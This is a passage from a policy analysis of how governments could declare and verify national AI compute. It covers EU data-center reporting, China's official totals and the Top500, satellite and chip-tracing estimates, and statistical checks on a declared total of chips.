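| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
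| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The 35% is not a compliance rate, because the estimated total includes an unknown number of sites below 500 kilowatts, most of which had no duty to report. About a fifth of the sites that did report were that small. The total is also uncertain because no member state could say how many data centers it had, and the researchers relied partly on a commercial directory that operators fill in voluntarily. Another directory lists 529 data centers in Germany. Using that count would lower the German rate from 73% to 63%.

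Some of the gaps arose because the reporting system was new. Germany and the Netherlands sent data late, Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and operators had trouble uploading returns for many sites at once. Estonia supplied ranges instead of exact figures, and the researchers left them out. Governments that prefer to declare their compute in broad bands would need to agree beforehand on how to add the bands up.

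A more lasting problem is that more than half of the reporting sites were colocation data centers, which rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers. The building's operator may not know what those servers can do, and its contracts may forbid it from sharing what it does know. Requiring chip counts only from building operators would run into the same problem, so a law would have to require them from whoever owns the chips.

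The data that did arrive contained large errors. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing power, but its computing equipment drew only about 1,760 kilowatts on average over the year, or 10% of capacity. The medians are more believable, at 1,287 kilowatts installed and about 610 drawn. About 94% of the 770 sites gave a usable capacity figure. At the reported average, those sites would total about 12.3 gigawatts, slightly more than the 12 gigawatts that Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* gives for the whole EU in 2025.

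Mistaken units could easily cause this. If the operator of a 5-megawatt site entered its capacity in watts on a form that asks for kilowatts, that one return would add 5 gigawatts to the total. The European Commission's researchers suspected outliers or misread units in some of the other figures. A government that added up unchecked returns could accidentally overstate its compute several times over, and a rival might well think it was bluffing.

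The public sees only aggregate figures, on an online dashboard. The European Commission said the reporting rules were needed because industry, consumers and governments need reliable information from data centers, but the rules class the figures for individual sites as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had asked for this clause. *Copy, paste, govern*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, shows passages of the final text that nearly match Microsoft's wording. Pollet (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers* that EU lawmakers asked the Commission in May 2026 to drop the clause.

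That July the Commission published a revised draft of a compulsory sustainability rating for data centers, with an electronic label (Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*). The public would learn more about individual sites from the label, though efficiency is not a measure of compute.

The AI Act adds information about training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or once it is clear that it will. Developers must also document the compute they used and provide the records on request. Because the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market but doesn't require a count of chips, the Commission may be able to learn more about a training run in Texas than about the chips in Frankfurt's data centers. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

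### China's national totals

China publishes something closer to a national compute total than either the US or the EU. In early 2024 its National Data Administration, industry ministry and two other agencies surveyed provincial authorities, large state companies and internet platforms. The National Data Administration reported that more than 2,200 computing centers had a combined capacity of about 230 exaFLOP/s in 2023. The industry ministry later reported 788 exaFLOP/s for mid-2025, counting only "intelligent" computing, the Chinese term for capacity suited to AI.

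The second figure covers a narrower category than the first, yet it is more than three times as large. Growth explains some of the difference, and a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds probably explains much of the rest. At 16-bit speed, 788 exaFLOP/s equals the combined speed of about 800,000 H100s. If the ministry had added up 8-bit speeds, the same total would represent half as many H100s.

These totals show that Chinese ministries have a working system for collecting compute figures. If Beijing declined to declare a total, it would be hard to attribute that to a lack of data. However, the totals don't include details of the chips, their owners or the sites, and it is unclear whether they cover military data centers.

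### An international count from substitutes

World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, tries to compare countries without a count of AI chips. It explains that data are scarce because companies guard them, countries have no common way of measuring, governments worry about national security and the technology is new. It therefore uses other figures as substitutes, and the American share of the world total depends heavily on which one a reader picks:

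| Measure | US share |
|---|---|
| Colocation data centers, by number | 26% |
| The 500 fastest listed supercomputers, by number | 35% |
| Colocation data centers, by power capacity | Nearly 40% |
| The same supercomputers, by speed | About 50% |
| Secure internet servers | 50% |

All of these figures are well below the 75% of high-performance AI compute that Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute to the United States. Colocation figures leave out the data centers that Google, Meta and others build for themselves, which hold much of the AI hardware. Figures for internet servers are a poor measure of AI compute.

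The supercomputer list is particularly misleading about China. High-income countries have 97% of the listed speed, which leaves at most 3% for China. But the list depends on owners submitting their results, and China has largely stopped submitting its newest machines. The list also ranks machines by 64-bit speed, which matters little for AI. The World Bank calls its findings "just indicative", and they are useful for showing how little compute poor countries have, but not for comparing China with the United States.

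### What a government could declare today

Here is how the reporting systems compare:

| System | What it counts | Who must report | Share that reported | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule, 2024 | Very large models and clusters | Their American developers and owners | Never took effect | Not settled |
| EIA survey | Energy use and features of sites of 1 megawatt or more | About 1,400 respondents, if answering is compulsory | Due to start in 2027 | Answers for individual sites |
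| EU data center database | Power, energy, water, server capacity | Sites of 500 kilowatts or more | 35% of all estimated sites | Figures for individual sites |
| AI Act | Training compute of each model | Developers that sell in the EU | No figure available | Most technical documentation |
| Chinese surveys | National capacity | Selected agencies and companies | No figure available | Sites, owners and chip models |

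A government could fill in some lines of a declaration now. It can use purchase and inventory records to count the chips it owns, and it can name the projects it funds or directs once the two sides agree on a definition. Grid and planning records should let it list most of the largest data centers, though it may need new legal authority to send another government details that companies gave in confidence. It can describe whatever safety practices developers publish or volunteer.

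The main total is the hardest part of the declaration to fill in. Neither the United States nor the EU requires owners to report all their AI chips by model, so either would have to create a new reporting duty, probably through a new law. Counting chips rented abroad would also require a new duty, since an energy survey covers only domestic sites. Any such law should also specify whether officials may use the answers in a declaration, because confidentiality rules like EIA's could otherwise prevent it.

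The paperwork would cost little. Voltgrid News puts the yearly reporting cost of EIA's survey at about $1.16 million for all respondents combined, roughly the price of 37 H100s at $31,000 each. Adding a few rows for chip models would raise that cost, but companies presumably already track how many of these chips they have. They are more likely to object on grounds of secrecy.

The EU database exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, and defence is mainly a national responsibility, so the Commission couldn't compile a full European total by itself. A commercial data center that rents some of its space to an army must report, but the form doesn't separate the army's share.

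A government generally needs no new law to count its own military's chips, because it can order the defence ministry to do so. It would then have to decide whether to release the number. If it included those chips in the national total without listing them separately, anyone who knew the number of other chips could find the military's by subtraction. For example, if the invented state's statistics office reported 370,000 chips in private hands and its diplomats declared 400,000 in all, the government must have 30,000. Rounding both figures to the nearest 50,000 would make its share harder to work out. The published figures would be 350,000 and 400,000, and the government's share could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 100,000.

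## National compute targets and announcements as declarations in practice

Governments already publish figures about their compute, mostly to attract investors and show ambition. This table gives one prominent announcement from each of eight states or blocs, with a recent public figure for what had come of it:

| | Announced | Date | Who pays | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,800 exaFLOP/s of AI computing by 2030 | September 2026 | Central and local government, state companies, private firms | 2,185 exaFLOP/s, June 2026 |
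| United States | Stargate: $500 billion and 10 gigawatts | January 2025 | Private investors | About 100,000 GB200s in Abilene, December 2025 |
| EU | Up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each | April 2025 | EU, member states, companies | No gigafactory known to be running |
| UK | 420 "AI exaFLOP/s" of public research computing by 2030 | July 2025 | Government | 21 exaFLOP/s at Isambard-AI in Bristol, July 2025 |
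| India | At least 10,000 AI chips for shared use | March 2024 | Private owners, with a state subsidy for users | About 38,000 chips enrolled, late 2025 |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips | October 2025 | Government and four companies | Government orders for about 13,000, 2025 |
| UAE | A 5-gigawatt campus | May 2025 | G42 and American partners | First 200 megawatts due in 2026, status unclear |
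| Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 megawatts for HUMAIN, starting with 18,000 GB300s | May 2025 | Public Investment Fund | US license for up to 35,000 GB300s, November 2025 |

These programs can't be ranked by size because their figures are in four different units and cover different things. Only 50,000 of South Korea's 260,000 chips are for its government, and India's figure counts chips that private companies have agreed to rent out.

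Even the two countries that use exaFLOP/s, Britain and China, measure it differently. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so its 21 exaFLOP/s is about 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. That is close to an H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity, which is four times its speed at the 16-bit precision used for China's recent totals. Converted at these speeds, the British target equals about 106,000 H100s and the Chinese target about 9.9 million. China's target is therefore about 93 times as large as Britain's, although the stated figures differ by a factor of only 23.

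### From 5 gigawatts to a few thousand chips

The UAE's campus shows how far an announcement can run ahead of the hardware. Stargate UAE is to take up 1 of its 5 gigawatts. By November 2025, six months after the announcement, the public figures looked like this:

| Stage | Figure | Rough H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Planned campus | 5 gigawatts | 7 million |
| Preliminary import agreement | Up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year | 1.25 million a year |
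| American license for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| Further licenses for Microsoft's sites | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| Chips Microsoft already had there | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 7,000 |

The last column is calculated by assuming 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip and about a third of an H100 per A100. Microsoft's chips were only part of the country's stock, and deliveries have probably grown since.

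A rival trying to judge what the UAE could train in 2026 would have learned more from the export licenses than from the campus plan. The first 200 megawatts have room for roughly 290,000 H100-equivalents, and G42's license covered less than a third of that. The American companies sharing the site would need their own licenses. Only the campus plan, however, shows how much compute the UAE hopes to have.

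### China's 300 exaFLOP/s

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. Their *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (MIIT, 2023) also set interim targets of 220 exaFLOP/s for 2023 and 260 for 2024. China reported about 230 exaFLOP/s for 2023 and 280 for 2024. The 2024 figure, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) attributes to MIIT, included 90 exaFLOP/s of AI computing.

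The plan combines ordinary servers, AI chips and supercomputers into one total without stating a number format, but it equates 1 exaFLOP/s with 500,000 mainstream server processors. That is 2 trillion operations per second per processor, which suggests 32-bit arithmetic.

The total also depends on how officials count it. For 2022, CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), a white paper from a state research institute, gives 180 exaFLOP/s for computing infrastructure such as data centers. Adding up the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years gives 302 exaFLOP/s, and by this count China had already passed its 2025 target when the agencies set it.

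China probably met the target on the original basis too, but no official total on that basis seems to be public for the end of 2025. The ministry had moved to a different scale by then. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports 788 exaFLOP/s of AI computing for June 2025, nearly nine times the 90 exaFLOP/s of six months earlier, which is too large an increase to come from construction alone. According to Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*, the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put AI computing at 725 exaFLOP/s in 2024.

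The change in number format noted earlier could explain most of the jump. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the 788 as a 16-bit figure, and an H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit AI calculations as in ordinary 32-bit ones. A foreign analyst who missed the change might have concluded that China had secretly added computing power equal to hundreds of thousands of chips in half a year.

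The newer figures fit together better:

| Date | AI computing, exaFLOP/s | Same speed in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The December figure comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Xinhua (2026) labels the latest figure as 16-bit and reports yearly growth of 177%, which matches the increase from 788. The agencies may not all count the same sites.

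These totals don't look inflated. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side chip count by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, including some 450,000 from smuggled chips. That is slightly more than the official total for December 2025, but ChinaTalk compares chips by their 8-bit speeds and its ranges are wide, so the two figures may agree partly by luck. ChinaTalk also estimates that China rents another million H100-equivalents abroad, which the national total presumably leaves out.

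The new target looks cautious as well. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) places it in the industry ministry's planning for the next five years. Reaching it by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 40% a year, but at the past year's pace China would get there around the end of 2027. Officials whose careers depend on meeting targets have a reason to set them low, so a rival shouldn't treat this one as an upper limit on China's compute.

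### Idle and unsuitable data centers

Installed chips may go largely unused. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises a March 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation, which cited Chinese news outlets reporting that up to 80% of newly built computing was unused. Officials had encouraged a rush of building, and TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports that this led to more than 500 announced projects, of which at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. If only 150 were finished, a rival who relied on announcements would have counted more than three times as many sites as were complete.

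Local politics explains much of the excess. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes poorer western provinces using subsidies and cheap power to compete for data centers, under a national plan to process eastern data in the west. Many sites lacked links fast enough to serve eastern users, and some ran at only 20–30% of capacity. President Xi publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing.

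In its 2023 plan, the central government told officials to demand a stronger case for new projects in areas where less than half the existing capacity was in use. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) still found large differences in how heavily AI data centers were used, particularly among those led by local governments or state-owned platforms.

Small computing centers are unsuitable for the largest jobs even when they work perfectly. CAICT writes that training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while centers in the range of 100 petaFLOP/s can adapt or run models. At 16-bit precision, 100 petaFLOP/s is roughly the speed of 100 H100s. If 150 local governments each built a center of that size, the national total would rise by the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s, but no single site could train a frontier model. The centers could in principle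 be linked, but doing so would be very difficult.

By mid-2026, officially reported utilisation was much higher. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide. The earlier reports concerned new AI sites during a slump, so this figure doesn't refute them. It may also measure something different from those reports. The 2023 plan used a term for how full the racks are, and a full rack can hold idle chips.

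Idle capacity is reassuring to a rival because it suggests that China gets less from its chips than the total implies. It is also worrying because, if 71.4% did refer to chip use, the idle remainder would equal about 630,000 H100s, which the government could try to use without importing more chips.

### China and the Top500

China, by contrast, kept its best supercomputers out of view for years. The Top500, the supercomputer list that the World Bank used in its comparison, comes out every June and November and relies on owners to submit their results.

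Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting supercomputers to the list. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, the last year before 2026 in which a Chinese machine led the list. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China withheld its fastest systems from about 2021, after the United States put more Chinese supercomputing organisations under export restrictions. *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, gives 2023. The dates may differ because China withdrew in stages, holding back its best machines first and the others later.

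Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the Top500 supercomputer list, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit to it. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that the reason was worsening relations with the United States. The usual explanation is that China feared a high ranking would bring more sanctions.

Outsiders still inferred that two unlisted machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, had passed 1 exaFLOP/s, because researchers had described work on them in papers for a supercomputing prize. The South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* adds a third machine, from the manufacturer Sugon, but notes that China had released too little detail to determine their capacity.

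China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers may leave out its fastest machines. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* gives the listed machines' combined speed as 1.398 exaFLOP/s in 2023 and 1.406 in 2024. Dongarra thought China had at least three machines of 1.3–1.7 exaFLOP/s each, which would make each one about as fast as the whole list combined.

China returned to the top of the Top500 in June 2026, when a machine in Shenzhen called LineShine entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, ahead of El Capitan, which the US government uses for nuclear weapons work. LineShine was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), although China had only 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163.

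Chinese officials had less to fear from this disclosure than from earlier ones because LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, which leaves the United States few parts to cut off. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that China's decision to submit LineShine surprised him more than its speed did. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought China wanted to persuade the world that export controls were useless.

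The ranking is also a poor measure of AI performance. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) places the machine fourth on a test that uses lower-precision arithmetic, at less than half El Capitan's speed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives its peak 16-bit speed as about 11 exaFLOP/s. That is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s, or half a percent of the AI capacity that China's industry ministry reported for the end of June 2026. Even in this disclosure, China did not say who manufactured the processor or how.

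LineShine's development began only in 2023, so it doesn't confirm the earlier guesses about hidden machines. But it does show that a state may publish its best result when doing so is useful and withhold the others. A yearly compute declaration would need to cover the same categories each time, even when the figures were embarrassing.

A rival relying on the Top500 list alone would have badly underestimated China's AI compute. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the 1,882 exaFLOP/s of AI computing that China reported in April with its Top500 total, which was over 6,000 times smaller. Most of that ratio comes from a difference in units. On the Top500's 64-bit standard, the reported figure would shrink to about 120–230 exaFLOP/s. That is still roughly 400 to 700 times the Top500 total, because the list never covered most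 AI data centers.

American companies are largely missing from it too. Amazon, Google and other cloud companies have built very large AI clusters but mostly don't submit them. Goodrich estimated that LineShine wouldn't reach the top five if they did.

### What a rival learns

Public targets are a fairly good guide to the direction of governments' plans. The table at the start of this section shows that all eight governments want more AI computing, that China is planning on a far larger scale than Britain, and that the Gulf states want to host other countries' chips as well as their own. A change in a target can also be informative. If China raised its 2030 goal from 9,800 to 20,000 exaFLOP/s, a rival would have reason to ask where the chips were coming from.

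These targets and announcements are much less useful for judging what a state could do next month. Most don't give chip models, sites or the military's share of the compute. China's regional figures narrow down the location a little. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 data centers with a total of 88 exaFLOP/s, about 66 of it for AI. CGTN's *China's 'digital valley' reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026) gives more than 150 exaFLOP/s for Guizhou, in the southwest, and says that some of its 50 data centers are still under construction. A rival couldn't tell from either figure whether the province had one huge cluster or dozens of small ones.

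The errors in these figures are mostly overstatements. A campus plan includes buildings that don't exist yet, and a national total includes chips that may be idle. China's 2030 target errs toward understatement, as does its long silence on supercomputers. A government preparing a real declaration could start by separating its announced figure into chips in use, chips installed but idle, chips on order and chips it hopes to buy.

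### Who has more left to disclose

One objection to compute declarations is that open countries have already published most of what they would declare. American and European governments publish their budgets, local authorities publish building and power permits, and listed companies report to their shareholders. If the United States listed its large commercial data centers, much of the list would repeat what outside researchers have already compiled. A similar list from China would reveal far more, so the Chinese government could reasonably see the exchange as unequal.

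Company filings even reveal part of China's compute stock. ChinaTalk relied largely on sellers' accounts to estimate China's legal purchases of foreign chips at 395,000–570,000 H100-equivalents. Its range for smuggled chips, which don't appear in company accounts, was much wider, at 193,500–1,345,000. Several Chinese chip makers plan to go public, and their prospectuses could show more about domestic production.

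Despite openness about individual companies, the United States publishes no national total for AI computing, while China does. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would answer.

The United States and China withhold different information. Outsiders know a good deal about where the largest American commercial sites are but have to estimate the national total, while China has published an official total but no official list of sites. An exchange might look fairer to both if the United States supplied a count by chip model and China supplied locations. China would still take the bigger risk, because disclosing a site's location makes it easier to target, and it would gain little by asking in return for American site data that is already public.

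## How far outsiders can check a declared total

A rival can compare a declared total with its own estimate. Analysts can trace chips from their makers to their buyers, or find data centers and estimate how many chips they hold. Intelligence agencies can add secret sources, but the estimates that anyone can examine come from researchers who use public information, above all Epoch AI.

### Following the chips

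Nvidia publishes its revenue but doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip. Epoch AI therefore estimates the prices and the mix of chip models, and uses them to calculate the number of chips from the revenue. Nvidia's computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. That would mean 3.3 million chips at an average price of $31,000, or 4.1 million at $25,000.

Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centers, so there are no comparable sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two sites serving Anthropic in January 2026 and assumes that these were about half of all those in use. If the true share were 40%, the total would be 3.25 million instead of 2.6 million. Most of the 90% ranges in *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

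According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner. That sets a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

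Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns chips but not which country they are in, so customs records are more useful for checking a territorial total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The ownership figures imply only 5.5% for China. Smuggled chips, which those figures seem to leave out, could explain much of the difference.

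### Finding the data centers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and many separate sites may be able to train one model together. But a rival that wants to locate a state's largest clusters still has to find the data centers that house them.

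Epoch AI often starts its search for a data center with a news report. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units outside, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

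Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's size from its cooling equipment. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and a calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gives about 212 megawatts.

Analysts then estimate how much power the computers use. If they don't know which chips are inside, they assume the building holds the kind its owner had recently been buying. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but errors are occasionally much larger. Its researchers once applied the wrong cooling model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps to catch such mistakes. For the site in Abilene, six sources give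 between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

The same methods work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Satellite images showed cooling fans turning at the first building in June 2025, and two more buildings were running by August 2026. By then the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

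Images don't show who uses a building. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but names ByteDance only as a possible owner of the chips.

Researchers have located a quickly growing share of the world's AI compute. The share was 15% in the figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports 27% for July 2026, with three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest. Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79%.

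Compute missing from Epoch AI's data isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, most of its entries are in the United States, and it generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the verified systems in China as a lower bound on the country's AI compute.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection of data centers reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centers look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. The limit comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

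Intelligence agencies may do better than that. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

How much computing power a site at the limit can hold depends on how efficient its chips are. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of Huawei chips should be easier to spot than an Nvidia cluster with the same performance because it would draw more power.

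Electricity statistics allow a rough check on the total declared for a region. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that internet data services in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has attracted 84 data center projects, used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts. If all of that power went to AI computing, it could run about 440,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's rate, or 1.3 million at the 0.7 kilowatts each assumed earlier. A claim that the city was running 3 million would be hard to believe. However, the statistics can't establish a minimum amount of AI compute, because they also cover ordinary cloud services.

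### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling is one of the least certain parts of China's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two ways of estimating how much smuggled compute had reached China by the end of 2025:

| Starting point | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cases of chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
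| Number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sells | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The top of the combined range is more than five times the bottom, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's central estimate of about 450,000 falls well within that range, but both estimates draw on the same earlier study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

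Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could also contribute, as they can to mismatched returns to the arms Register.

An upper bound on Chinese chip production is easier to estimate, because production depends on a few scarce components. One is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

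The amount China has produced so far takes some subtraction. If legal imports came to 395,000–570,000 H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, the two sets of figures imply:

| | Compute in the starting figure | After subtracting smuggled chips | Left for Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.8 million inside China | 1.35 million | 780,000–955,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.12 million with Chinese owners | 1.12 million, since it seems to exclude them | 550,000–725,000 |

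Epoch AI's result may be lower because Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer it tracks. These ranges cover only the uncertainty about legal imports, so the real margin of error is wider. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, including what it rents abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8–4.8 million.

### Two errors in outside estimates

In one known case, outsiders overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and the company corrected them in December 2026. It said that most of the year's models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a figure that includes the later stages of training, as backslashN notes. But Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so outsiders can't calculate how large their errors were.

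Such estimates can easily be too high, because a cluster is easier to observe than how its owner divides it between uses. Suppose analysts find 100,000 H100s at a site and assume that all of them were used for 90 days to train one model. They would estimate 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer had used 30,000 for that model and the rest for customers and experiments, the true figure would be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the estimate, even though the analysts had counted the chips correctly.

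Anthropic's statement is therefore weak evidence about how well outsiders count chips. Epoch AI's April 2026 correction is more relevant. Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated its estimate of the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. If Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 3.36 million predates the correction, the right figure is closer to 2.4 million.

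Epoch AI could fix that mistake by checking its own data, but only Anthropic could reveal how much compute it had used. Developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside, but thought the issue had become too important to stay silent about.

### A declaration of one million chips

Suppose a state declares 1.0 million H100-equivalents, and outsiders estimate 1.2 million, give or take 25%. The declared figure falls within their range of 0.9 to 1.5 million, so they can't refute it. It would fall outside their range only if their margin of error were below about 17%.

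At the speeds assumed earlier, the missing chips could do this much training:

| True total | Chips left out | Training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | None, since the state has overstated by 100,000 | – |
| 1.0 million | None | – |
| 1.2 million | 200,000 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1.5 million | 500,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

Even 200,000 undeclared chips could do six times the 10^26 FLOP of training that most of the year's Claude models stayed below. The same gap in a declared total would matter more as efficiency improves. These figures are upper limits, because reaching them would require the chips to spend the whole period on training and, for a single model, to work together.

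The outside estimate is still a reason for suspicion. If 25% is the margin for a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate alone implies an 86% chance that the state has more chips than it declares. But an honest state's total could also fall 200,000 chips below the estimate, because Epoch AI generally counts chips when their makers deliver them, sometimes to a company that assembles servers, and doesn't explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired.

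The two figures may also refer to different dates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a state's stock would grow from 1.0 to 1.2 million in ten weeks.

A margin of 25% is optimistic for a country as hard to study as China. ChinaTalk's range runs from 36% below its central figure to 71% above it. Applied to an estimate of 1.2 million chips, those margins would give a range of about 0.8 to 2.1 million. The state could then have left out more than a million chips, which is more than it declared.

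### Site lists and serial numbers

A list of sites would give outsiders much more to check than a single total. Suppose the state says that its 1.0 million H100-equivalents are at ten sites, with 100,000 at each. If satellite images then showed an eleventh site of that size, the declaration would be wrong, however uncertain the national estimate was. Without the list, the state could say that its total already included the eleventh site.

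The list could also expose a state that understated every site. Suppose each one really holds 120,000. An estimate for a single site might be off by 40%, too much to prove anything. But if the errors at the ten sites are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the sum falls to about 13%:

40% ÷ √10 ≈ 13%

If the outsiders' estimates again came to 1.2 million, their range would be about 1.05 to 1.35 million, which excludes the declared 1.0 million. The range would be wider if the errors had a common cause, such as assuming the wrong chip at every site. A list of sites is also less useful for sites below 10 megawatts, which satellites may miss.

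Checking serial numbers can reveal undeclared chips at a site of any size. Suppose chip makers' records show deliveries of 1.2 million H100s to the state, but its list of serial numbers omits 200,000 of them. A verifier who checked 20 random numbers from the makers' records would have a 97% chance of finding at least one missing from the list. If the state had omitted only 12,000 chips, or 1%, checking 300 numbers would give a 95% chance.

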